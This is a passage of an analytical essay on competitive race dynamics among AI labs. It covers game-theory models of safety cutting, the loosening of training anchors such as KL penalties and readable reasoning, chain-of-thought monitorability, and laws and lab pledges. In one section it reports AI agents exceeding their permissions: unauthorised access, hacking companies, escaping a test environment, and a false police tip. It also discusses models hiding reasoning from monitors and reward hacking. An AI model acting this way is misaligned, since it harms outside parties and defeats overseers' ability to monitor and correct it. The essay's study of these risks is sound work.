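A is better off loosening its constraints whether or not B does. It gets 56 instead of 50 if B keeps its constraints, and 42 instead of 36 if B loosens them. The same is true for B. Both therefore loosen, and each ends up with 42 instead of 50 without becoming more likely to win.

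Now suppose that loosening gains 1 point instead of 10. A lab that loosens alone gets 51 − 4 = 47, which is worse than the 50 it gets if neither lab loosens. If its rival has already loosened, it gets 45 by not loosening and 42 by loosening too. Loosening leaves a lab worse off in both cases, so neither lab does it.

The break-even gain is 4 points, which is the lab's own expected loss from the extra risk. The lab's decision therefore depends on how the gain compares with the risk it thinks it is adding. A lab that puts the extra risk at 0.1% will loosen for a gain of a single point. Something like this may have happened with the KL penalty. Removing it seems to gain little, but developers had little reason to believe that a β of 0.001 was preventing a disaster. If they were right, the loosening did little harm, and an outsider who saw only the change in β couldn't distinguish it from a dangerous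 race.

In the 10-point version, each lab loosens its constraint both because it wants to take winning chances from its rival and because it ignores the 4 points its rival loses as a result. If the labs had to count that loss, the break-even gain would rise to 8 points, so they would not loosen for a gain of 6 points but still would for a gain of 10.

Game theorists call the 10-point version a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that it misdescribes the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every cognitive task. They write mostly about states. They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the racer too, and that winning may not bring the dominance that advocates of racing expect, so being the only one to race is worth less than the dilemma assumes. They accept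 that racing may make sense against a rival that is certain to race, but they think a country can influence whether its rival does. In effect, they argue that the real payoffs are closer to those in the 1-point version.

### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; journal version 2016) presents an early formal model in which n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The parameter e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

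Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s·e. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it is now ε more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s·e/μ = 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(e·n)

or full safety, s = 1, if μ is at least e·n. A large μ means that capability mostly decides the race and skimping on safety buys little. The teams then behave like the labs in the 1-point example.

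Two hostile teams (e = 1) with μ = 1 choose a safety level of s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. In the two-team case, halving the enmity to e = 0.5 restores full safety.

In this model, the chance of disaster rises as teams know more about capabilities. With two hostile teams and μ = 2, it is zero if neither team knows any capability. It is 33% if each team knows only its own, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risk. It is 42% if each team also knows the other's, because a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead.

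Adding teams usually raises the danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is large. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and the most capable of many teams is rarely weak.

### More firms, and racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms as dividing scarce resources between speed and safety, rather than choosing a safety level. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. In the model, spreading the same industry-wide resources over more firms shifts resources toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom.

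The model also has a critical number of firms, above which they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value rather than a positive one. Extending the two-lab example shows how this can happen. If N labs have all loosened, each gets a payoff of 100/N − 4N, which is 42 for two labs, zero for five and about −7 for six. The sixth lab still does better by staying, because if it quit it would win nothing and face a 20% risk from the other five, for a payoff of −20. Dziuda gives essentially this reason in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the economists work.

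Giving each firm more resources always speeds up arrival, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, more resources can make the race safer because each firm spends some of them on safety. In the model, a firm that can credibly commit to caution also leads its rivals to slow down, which can leave all of them better off.

### When rivals can see each other slow down

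In the models described so far, firms cannot reward a rival's caution or punish its haste during the race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms adjust their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capabilities are at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time and end both firms' profits.

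A firm's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate b with its rival's. Suppose the two firms are level, right at the limit of what is safe, and that going beyond it brings a constant risk λ per unit of time. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow at g(a − b) without risk. If both race, profits grow at a − b but the firms face λ. Racing is better for them only if

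λ < (1 − g)(a − b)

A firm that slows down alone gives up more, because its rival's capability keeps growing. Each unit of capability it forgoes costs it a, not a − b. Against a rival that always races, it will therefore keep racing until λ exceeds (1 − g)a. This produces three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms race, and they cannot sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, racing and pacing are both stable. Each firm does best by doing what its rival does.
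- If λ is above (1 − g)a, pacing is stable, and a race that never lets up isn't.

In the middle case, a firm's best choice depends on what its rival does, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma loosening was best regardless. In one of the paper's examples, a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and the effective risk of 0.9 falls between them. Per unit of initial profit, firms that start level earn 0.40 each if both pace and 0.345 each if both race. But a firm with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows down for a while and its rival keeps racing, slightly less than the 0.345 it would get by racing too. Which outcome the firms reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

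Two firms can keep each other to a safe pace by threatening that if either speeds up, both will race from then on. This works only if each firm notices when the other speeds up.

Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between developing a model internally and deploying it, and assume that a rival sees only deployed models. A firm that secretly races builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. In the numerical example above, the risk grows as the firms move further past the safe limit. If the risk were instead a constant 0.9 and the other numbers were unchanged, the formula for secret racing would give a payoff of 0.382 at a lag of 0.3 units of time. Pacing gives 0.40, so the firms would keep pacing. At a lag of 1, secret racing would give 0.410, and the firms would stop pacing. The break-even lag is about 0.61. If the risk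 is at or above the upper threshold, the firms keep pacing at any lag, because each prefers to pace even without the threat of retaliation.

In an earlier model, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can't start again. If rivals observe each other perfectly, there is a limit to how far the race can go. But if monitoring is very noisy, in some equilibria neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. When each firm doubts strongly enough that the other is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

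These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information raises the danger, but they concern a different kind of information. Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are and cannot respond to a rival's safety choice. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond to it. A leaderboard mostly provides the first kind of information, and an inspector inside a lab could provide the second.

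### What people did in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to a visible rival. They paired online participants as competing companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development, and each could see the other's earlier choices. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or the two split the prize if they tied.

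Choosing Unsafe put only the player who chose it at risk. A player who won or tied could lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Even at 90%, the temptation to play Unsafe was strong. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe each get a payoff of 59. If one of them plays Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize and expects about 99 after allowing for the risk, while the other gets 8.6. If both always choose Unsafe, each expects only 6.8.

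Neither preregistered prediction held up. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk in a separate task didn't predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The strongest predictor was the rival's last move. For a player who was level and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Players also tended to choose Unsafe less often when they were ahead and more often when they were behind. This pattern is weaker, since it was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for each player's first move. All these patterns need a fresh test, because the researchers found them after their original predictions had failed. They are also only associations, since each choice depended on everything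 that had happened earlier in the race.

The experiment captures the incentive to win but not the shared risk, because a reckless winner harmed nobody else. Players could also see each other's safety choices clearly, which rival labs rarely can.

### How much of the race comes from the prize?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the two forces from the two-lab example. In its model, three labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to capability research during a "takeoff", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower research leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab keeps a business of fixed value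 and one also wins a prize. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against a rival by 2.5.

Each lab asks how far an extra month of delay must cut the cumulative hazard to be worthwhile. (A cut of 1% here means a reduction of 0.01 in a total that starts at about 1.39 when the labs race.) For the three labs acting together, the answer is the monthly discount rate, r, or 0.25%. For a lab deciding alone among N labs, it is

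N·r + κ(N − 1)π

where κ measures how much a head start helps and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. The factor N appears because a lab counts only one Nth of the hazard that its own speed adds. With N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%. The total is about 8.3%, or 33 times what the labs would require together.

Gan then removes each force in turn:

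| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize for speed closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the labs already count all the hazard they add, removing the prize closes only 39%. The order matters because the effects of the prize and of ignoring harm to others multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the harm in effect triples the weight on everything it gains from speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%, and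 ignoring harm to others becomes the larger cause.

These percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Gan assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then chose the κ that makes this their best strategy. Discounting and ignored harm can account for only 0.75% a month, so the rest had to come from the prize. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

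Labs might also race because they think the danger is small. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, the model can explain why labs race as fast as Gan assumes without including a prize. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%, although Gan argues that the chance for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow down from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that caution by one firm slows its rivals. But in Gan's model, when one of three equal labs makes a small cut, its rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's existing business, and speed up if it is worth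 less.

Making research safer doesn't remove the pressure either. If every lab must use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, racing labs raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, which is all that remains. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, but it would be 4% if the labs also followed a common rule on speed.

The race disappears if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, because no lab can then get ahead and each lab's research raises the risk from the frontier they all share. In practice, labs publish with delays and keep some findings private, so part of the race would remain.

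### When safety sells

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more encouraging result for ordinary accidents, such as a chatbot giving customers bad legal advice. One provider supplies a model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates fees with each business. The businesses can add their own safety training before competing for customers. Accidents cost them money through fines or damage to their reputation.

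Competition generally leads these businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. The size of the effect depends on the number of businesses, m, and on how similar their products are, γ, which runs from 0 to 1. Compared with an industry that coordinates, each competing business values a given cut in accident costs more highly, by a factor of

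(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

With γ = 0.5, this factor is 1.33 for two businesses and 2.33 for five. The desire to take business from rivals made Gan's labs go faster, but it makes these companies safer because here safety wins customers.

The provider has weaker incentives to spend on safety. Its safety work benefits every business that uses the model, but it recovers only part of that benefit through fees, so it may spend too little. Competition also lowers profits, and in some ranges total safety spending falls as rivals' products become more similar.

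Two assumptions limit how well this result applies to anchors. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety spending never makes the AI model less useful. An anchor that slows the growth of reasoning breaks the second assumption. The developer that sets the anchor corresponds to Tsoy's provider, the company that may invest too little in safety.

### Why the predictions differ

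The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about who bears the harm, what rivals can see and whether caution attracts customers.

| Model | Who bears the harm | Can rivals see and answer the choice? | Does safety sell? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Every team | No | No | Less safety, unless skimping buys little |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Every firm | Only a credible commitment | No | More firms, more risk |
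| Fudenberg and Koh | Both firms | Yes, after a lag | No | Pacing is possible if the risk is high enough and the lag short enough |
| Gan | Every lab | No | No | Labs go much faster than under a common rule |
| Tsoy | The business whose product fails | Not before choosing its own | Yes | Competing businesses spend more on safety, but the provider may not |

In all of these models, the labs ignore harm to the public. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about wider losses would find it easier to slow down. In the two-lab example, a disaster that also caused everyone else a loss of 10,000 would not change the labs' choices.

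Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe how this problem could grow. They argue that the cost of automating a task is falling quickly, while human time limits how far the cost of checking the result can fall. As the gap widens, companies find it profitable to deploy systems that nobody has properly checked, keeping the gain while others bear much of the risk. Customers can't reward safety they are unable to verify, so the market pressure in Tsoy's model would weaken on the tasks that are hardest to check.

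### From speed to anchors

A change in β differs from the choices in these models in ways that weaken several of their predictions.

A lab can loosen an imitation constraint by removing a KL penalty, which takes a small edit and saves some computing power. By contrast, a lab that slows down loses months of progress, and a lab that funds safety research gives up computing power. The result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which more firms shift a limited budget from safety to speed, doesn't carry over directly, because a lab could remove the penalty and expand its safety team at the same time.

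Rivals also can't see that a developer has loosened an anchor unless it publishes its recipe. For the leading closed labs, the lag in Fudenberg and Koh's model is effectively infinite. If the risk is a constant 0.9, racing that a rival never detects yields a payoff of 0.417, more than the 0.40 from pacing, so threats can't stop firms from racing. If the risk grows with distance from the safe limit, as in the paper's example, undetected racing yields just under 0.40, so the danger alone is barely enough to deter it. Unless labs saw that much danger in loosening an anchor, they would need outside inspection of training to rely on a mutual promise to keep it. Without inspection, each lab would keep only the anchors it wanted for its own reasons.

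The same secrecy also prevents the kind of escalation that Fernández Domingos and Han observed, because a lab can't copy a rival's β without knowing its value. The lab can still respond to the rival's scores, prices and launch dates, but loosening an anchor is only one way to catch up. Open developers can see each other's recipes, so a looser setting can spread quickly among them. But quick copying also shortens the first developer's advantage, which is a weak version of Gan's result about open publication.

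A lab can also restore the penalty in its next training run. Speed creates a lasting lead in the economic models of racing, whereas a bad training choice may affect only one generation of AI models. Experimenting with looser settings is therefore less dangerous than the racing models imply, with two exceptions. A developer cannot recall weights it has released, and a lab that trains its next model on the last one's outputs may pass on habits that the looser setting allowed.

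The prediction about the size of the gain holds up best, because it assumes only that a lab weighs its own gains against its own losses. Competition should put the most pressure on constraints that greatly reduce capability or take a lot of time or money, and a weak KL penalty doesn't seem to be one of them. Recurrent depth, the disputed feature of GPT-6 Astra, is more likely to set off a dangerous race, because it can save a lot of computing power and may make reasoning harder to monitor.

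The effect of close rivals probably still holds too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team. With e = 1, a lead of 0.8 allows a safety level of 0.8, and a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1. A lab with a comfortable lead can accept a few weeks' delay from any kind of anchor.

The difference between private and shared harm also applies to anchors. Customers notice when a coding model cheats on tests or a chatbot switches languages, so a lab that loosens the relevant anchor loses sales. By Tsoy's logic, competition may protect that anchor. Customers are much less likely to notice a loss of monitorability, especially if the lab already hides the raw reasoning from them. If that loss let a dangerous model go undetected, most of the harm would fall on other people. The models' warning is clearest for anchors that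 mainly benefit people who aren't paying for the product.

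## Which constraints are likely to be dropped next, and what could keep them?

Readable reasoning is the constraint most likely to loosen next, because loosening it can save a lot of computing power and most of the added risk falls on people outside the lab. Most open-weight developers have already dropped the KL penalty in mathematics and code, and model-written examples are steadily replacing human-written ones. Current laws and promises mostly require labs to disclose information, not to keep a particular training constraint. The main exception is OpenAI's promise not to train on its models' reasoning, which covers only one of the ways that reasoning becomes unreadable.

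The forecasts about the KL penalty and SFT are based on recipes from open-weight developers. The forecast about readable reasoning and nearly all the evidence about promises and laws concern closed labs.

### A rule for the forecast

A constraint is likely to go early if:

- loosening it brings a gain that the lab can measure
- the harm falls on others, or comes late
- outsiders can't see the change
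- training stays stable without it, so the lab needs no substitute

The conditions on gain and harm are supported by the economic models, in which a lab takes a risk when its own gain exceeds its own expected loss. Visibility matters because customers, regulators and rivals can object only to changes they know about. Stability matters because a lab that needs a constraint to finish a training run will keep it regardless of its views on safety. NVIDIA kept a small KL penalty for this reason.

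The rule fits what developers did in 2025, but this is weak evidence because the rule was based on those choices. Using it to forecast their later choices is a fairer test.

| Constraint | Gain from loosening | Harm on others, or late? | Hidden from outsiders? | Training stable without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty in mathematics and code | Small, mostly speed | Probably little harm | At closed labs | Usually |
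| KL penalty in long agent tasks | Small | Yes | At closed labs | If other limits replace it |
| KL penalty in chat and safety training | Unclear | Partly | At closed labs | Less reliably |
| SFT on human-written examples | Large saving in cost | Late | Mostly | Yes, with model-written examples |
| Readable reasoning | Large saving in computing power | Yes | Only partly | Yes |

In the forecasts below, "flagship recipe" means the published training method of a developer's best model at the time. The confidence figures are rough probabilities.

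| Constraint | Judgement | Confidence | What would prove it wrong by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty in mathematics and code | Stays off, or too weak to matter | 90% | Most flagship recipes published in 2027 penalise drift from a fixed starting model in these subjects |
| KL penalty in long agent tasks | Stays off, while limits on drift from the sampler remain | 80% | Two large developers publish flagship recipes that penalise agents for drift from a fixed starting model |
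| KL penalty in chat and safety training | Weakens, but some developers keep it | 60% | No flagship recipe published in 2027 reports a KL penalty at this stage |
| SFT on human-written examples | The SFT stage survives, but people write less of its material | 85% | A large developer reports that people wrote most of the reasoning examples used to fine-tune a new flagship |
| Readable reasoning | Weakens further without disappearing | 80% | OpenAI's last flagship system card of 2027 reports monitorability at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level, or a leading lab releases a flagship that writes no reasoning at all |

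Published recipes will settle the first four forecasts, so all four could come true while the closed labs do something else.

### The KL penalty in three settings

Few constraints remain to be dropped in mathematics and code. The penalty would probably return only if very long runs began to damage other abilities and a penalty prevented this more efficiently than mixing other tasks into the training. A penalty measured from the previous policy, like those in the Kimi recipes, wouldn't contradict the forecast.

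Developers have a better reason to bring the penalty back for agents. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists several incidents. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents also gained unauthorised access to OpenAI's own systems. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a testing environment and hacked several companies. OpenAI agents had also attacked the software service RubyGems in May, which independent researchers discovered only months later. Most of this harm fell on parties other than the developers. A penalty that keeps agents close to the behaviour of a well-behaved starting model looks like a natural remedy.

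But a KL penalty is poorly suited to long tasks. Suppose a model drifts by 0.01 nats per token and β is 0.001. Over a mathematics answer of 1,000 tokens, the total penalty is 0.01, which is small compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Over an agent task of 200,000 tokens, the total is 2, twice the reward for success, so the agent would do better to stay close to the starting model and fail. If the developer averages the penalty over tokens instead, it is 0.00001 in both cases and barely restrains the model. A developer worried about break-ins is more likely to penalise agents for exceeding their permissions and to monitor what they do. This prediction is less certain than the one for mathematics because another serious incident could change what developers are willing to try.

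The KL penalty is most likely to survive in chat and safety training, where the original worry about learned judges still applies. DeepSeek varies the penalty's strength by domain, and Ono and colleagues' method against reward hacking still failed when they made the penalty too weak. But Microsoft trained a specialist in helpfulness and safety with no KL term, and Zhipu used human-written answers and distillation instead. Because a developer could easily anchor this part of training in another way, the penalty's estimated chance of surviving here is only slightly above even.

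Customers also provide some protection because they notice bizarre prose, but they probably won't notice that a model has become slightly more willing to help with something dangerous.

### Human-written examples

Labs don't seem likely to drop SFT itself. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* describes fine-tuning on long chains of thought before RL as common practice, and Microsoft's decision to start RL without such examples is still unusual. However, the source of these examples is changing.

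Replacing expert-written answers with model-written ones can save a lot of money. If an expert charges $50 per worked answer, a million answers, about the number Microsoft used in its self-distillation, would cost $50 million. If a model writes 10,000 tokens per answer at $10 per million tokens, the same number would cost $100,000, or 10 cents each. Filtering out the bad answers adds to the cost, but a program can do much of the filtering in mathematics and code. The model's answers may also be better than the expert's.

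Any harm from this substitution would build up slowly, as each model inherits habits that its predecessor acquired through RL, so each release may not look much worse than the last. Outsiders see little of the substitution because a developer can truthfully report an SFT stage without saying who wrote the examples.

Companies will probably keep using human writing where customers can tell the difference, as Zhipu did with the exemplars it used to keep GLM-5's prose natural. They may also keep it for safety training, because a company might not want a model to define its own standard of good behaviour. Both uses need far fewer examples than reasoning does.

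### Readable reasoning

Looped architectures offer the largest measured gain in the table, and shorter reasoning also saves money. If a lab adopts either and a monitor then misses a dangerous plan, most of the people harmed are likely to be outside the lab.

In their position paper, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues distinguish two ways the constraint protects people. On hard problems, a model has to write down intermediate results because it can't finish without them. On easier ones, it only tends to write them down, and more training could remove that tendency. The boundary between these hard and easier problems is moving. When UK AISI tested how well models do mathematics without writing out their reasoning, the limit was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. If the same limits applied to planning an attack, a plan that needed 20 minutes of thought would usually have shown up in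 Sol's written reasoning, but Astra could often have made it without writing it down.

In May 2026, UK AISI predicted that the foundations of oversight would erode without effective intervention, and Taylor and colleagues' findings in December fit that prediction. The LessWrong essay *Astra is hard to monitor* goes further and gives very high odds that within a year, monitoring of reasoning won't be able to do the job labs now rely on it for.

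That may be too pessimistic, since Astra's longer reasoning still seems to show in the text and monitors can read its actions too. The visibility condition also holds only partly for readable reasoning. Nobody outside a lab can detect a change in β from the finished model, but a tester with suitable access can measure how much a model solves without writing out its reasoning. Bad results embarrass the lab and give critics something specific to object to.

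### What the 2025 position paper asked for

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues asked frontier developers to build good tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. For instance, if monitorability falls during a run, a developer might prefer an earlier checkpoint. A developer considering an architecture without monitorable reasoning might think about whether to proceed, and document the decision if it deploys the model.

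Suppose a lab is choosing between two checkpoints from the same training run. The final one solves 73% of customers' tasks, and a monitor catches 80% of its misbehaviour. An earlier one solves 70%, and the monitor catches 90%. If both misbehave once in 1,000 tasks, then over a million tasks the monitor misses 200 cases with the final checkpoint and 100 with the earlier one. Choosing the earlier checkpoint would halve the undetected misbehaviour but lower the success rate by 3 percentage points. Customers would see the lower success rate in every comparison with a rival, but few would see the missed cases.

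The group accepted that developers might sometimes give up some readable reasoning, and gave the example of a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in alignment. It also warned that firm commitments to protect reasoning in its present form might rule out better safety methods. It made no recommendation on showing raw reasoning to users, because doing so could pressure companies to train models to make that reasoning look safe.

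OpenAI has done much of the testing and publishing. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., April 2026) released most of the datasets in OpenAI's test suite and the code for its scoring method, so other labs can run the same tests. OpenAI also reported Astra's lower monitorability in its system card, but it released Astra anyway. Pachocki's statement that OpenAI limited recurrent depth to keep the reasoning legible suggests that monitorability influenced the design, but outsiders can't tell how much without knowing which alternatives OpenAI considered.

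### What OpenAI has promised

*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, restated the company's "ongoing commitment" not to put direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models. OpenAI also promised to report controllability in future system cards, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It described the controllability test as a way to get early warning if models get better at shaping or hiding their reasoning.

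The score meant to serve as an early warning has since risen. In March, no frontier model that OpenAI tested followed more than 15.4% of instructions about how to write its reasoning. Astra followed 60.9% in September, but on texts of a set length, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable. OpenAI kept its promise to report the score, but it had not said what it would do if the score rose.

The commitment on direct pressure has a similar gap. It doesn't stop OpenAI from changing the architecture or training on model-generated data, both of which its own researchers studied as influences on monitorability. The commitment also sets no minimum level of monitorability. OpenAI has already broken it by accident, though Redwood Research hopes that the company's new detection system will prevent a repeat.

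OpenAI's safety arguments may protect readable reasoning better than the promise does. Wang and colleagues call monitorability "a core pillar" of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. If reasoning becomes unreadable, OpenAI bears part of the harm because it has to find other evidence for those arguments. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI has no promising backup yet, although it is investing in other methods. But OpenAI seems to be preparing for this protection to weaken, and has not promised to preserve it.

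The extra training stage that Bakker and Anwar propose could help, but it could also give labs less reason to protect monitorability during RL, because they might expect to repair it afterward. Nobody has tested the repair on a frontier model.

### Do the laws reach training methods?

European rules come closest. Developers of general-purpose AI who sign the EU's code of practice report on their most capable models to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these developers. The position paper asked developers to report on monitorability voluntarily, and Constantin notes that under the code, signatories file this information with the Office. The AI Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation, which under Annex XI includes training methods, key design choices with their rationale, and what the model is designed to optimise for. An accurate answer to that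 last item could hardly leave out what the RL rewarded, and should probably mention any KL penalty.

A regulator can learn about a training constraint from this documentation, but it doesn't require anyone to keep the constraint. The public and rival labs don't see the documentation, so labs couldn't use it to verify one another's restraint, which mattered for pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An official would have to read it, notice that a constraint had been dropped, and have grounds to object.

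California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents. It neither requires nor forbids any training method, but two of its provisions are relevant. The framework must address the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

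SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so it can also make a voluntary promise enforceable. If OpenAI wrote its rule against grading reasoning into its framework, a breach could bring a fine of up to $1 million. The fine is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run, though the publicity might hurt the company more. But the same provision gives cautious legal departments a reason to promise less. Much depends on how officials apply the law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

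New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. These duties don't cover training methods either. A lab could remove every KL penalty and adopt a heavily looped architecture without breaking either state's law, as long as it followed its published framework and made the required reports.

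Britain has more technical expertise than legal power. UK AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) on October 12, three weeks after the prime minister committed the country to work towards principles and standards for secure, transparent AI development. The institute says that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. It wants to work with companies on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, but it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

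A practice agreed among developers could still affect choices that outsiders can't see. If developers agreed to measure monitorability before and after RL, for example, a lab that skipped the measurement would have to explain why. But *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI can't compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. The 30.9-minute result for Astra came from such voluntary access, and a lab that disliked findings like this could decline the next test.

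Some members of parliament want to go further. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed gaps in the country's approach, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of controls on training and internal deployment. Controls on training could in principle cover anchors, but a rule about one particular setting would probably become outdated. If a 2024 law had required a KL penalty, it would have protected people very little, and developers could have satisfied it with a reference policy reset every few hundred steps.

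### Anthropic's delay as a test of restraint

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The statement describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. Despite this pressure, Anthropic slowed down a little in November.

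Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, according to a passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

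Anthropic's six-week delay may give everyone else much less than six weeks of extra time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5% to 7% of its length. The forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. It is small because Anthropic paused one pretraining run and not its other research. The delay may also have shortened Anthropic's lead by less than six weeks, because the postponed run can use what the researchers learn in the meantime.

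Amodei also announced an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. For legislation, Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. These waits recur with every new model, so they have more effect:

| Measure | Modelled delay | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining put off by six weeks, once | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
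| 14-day wait after each model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60-day wait after each model | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so its figures aren't independent support. Gould and Bostock explain that a wait achieves fairly little because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer inadequate. Häggström optimistically assumes that six more generations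 of Claude will separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

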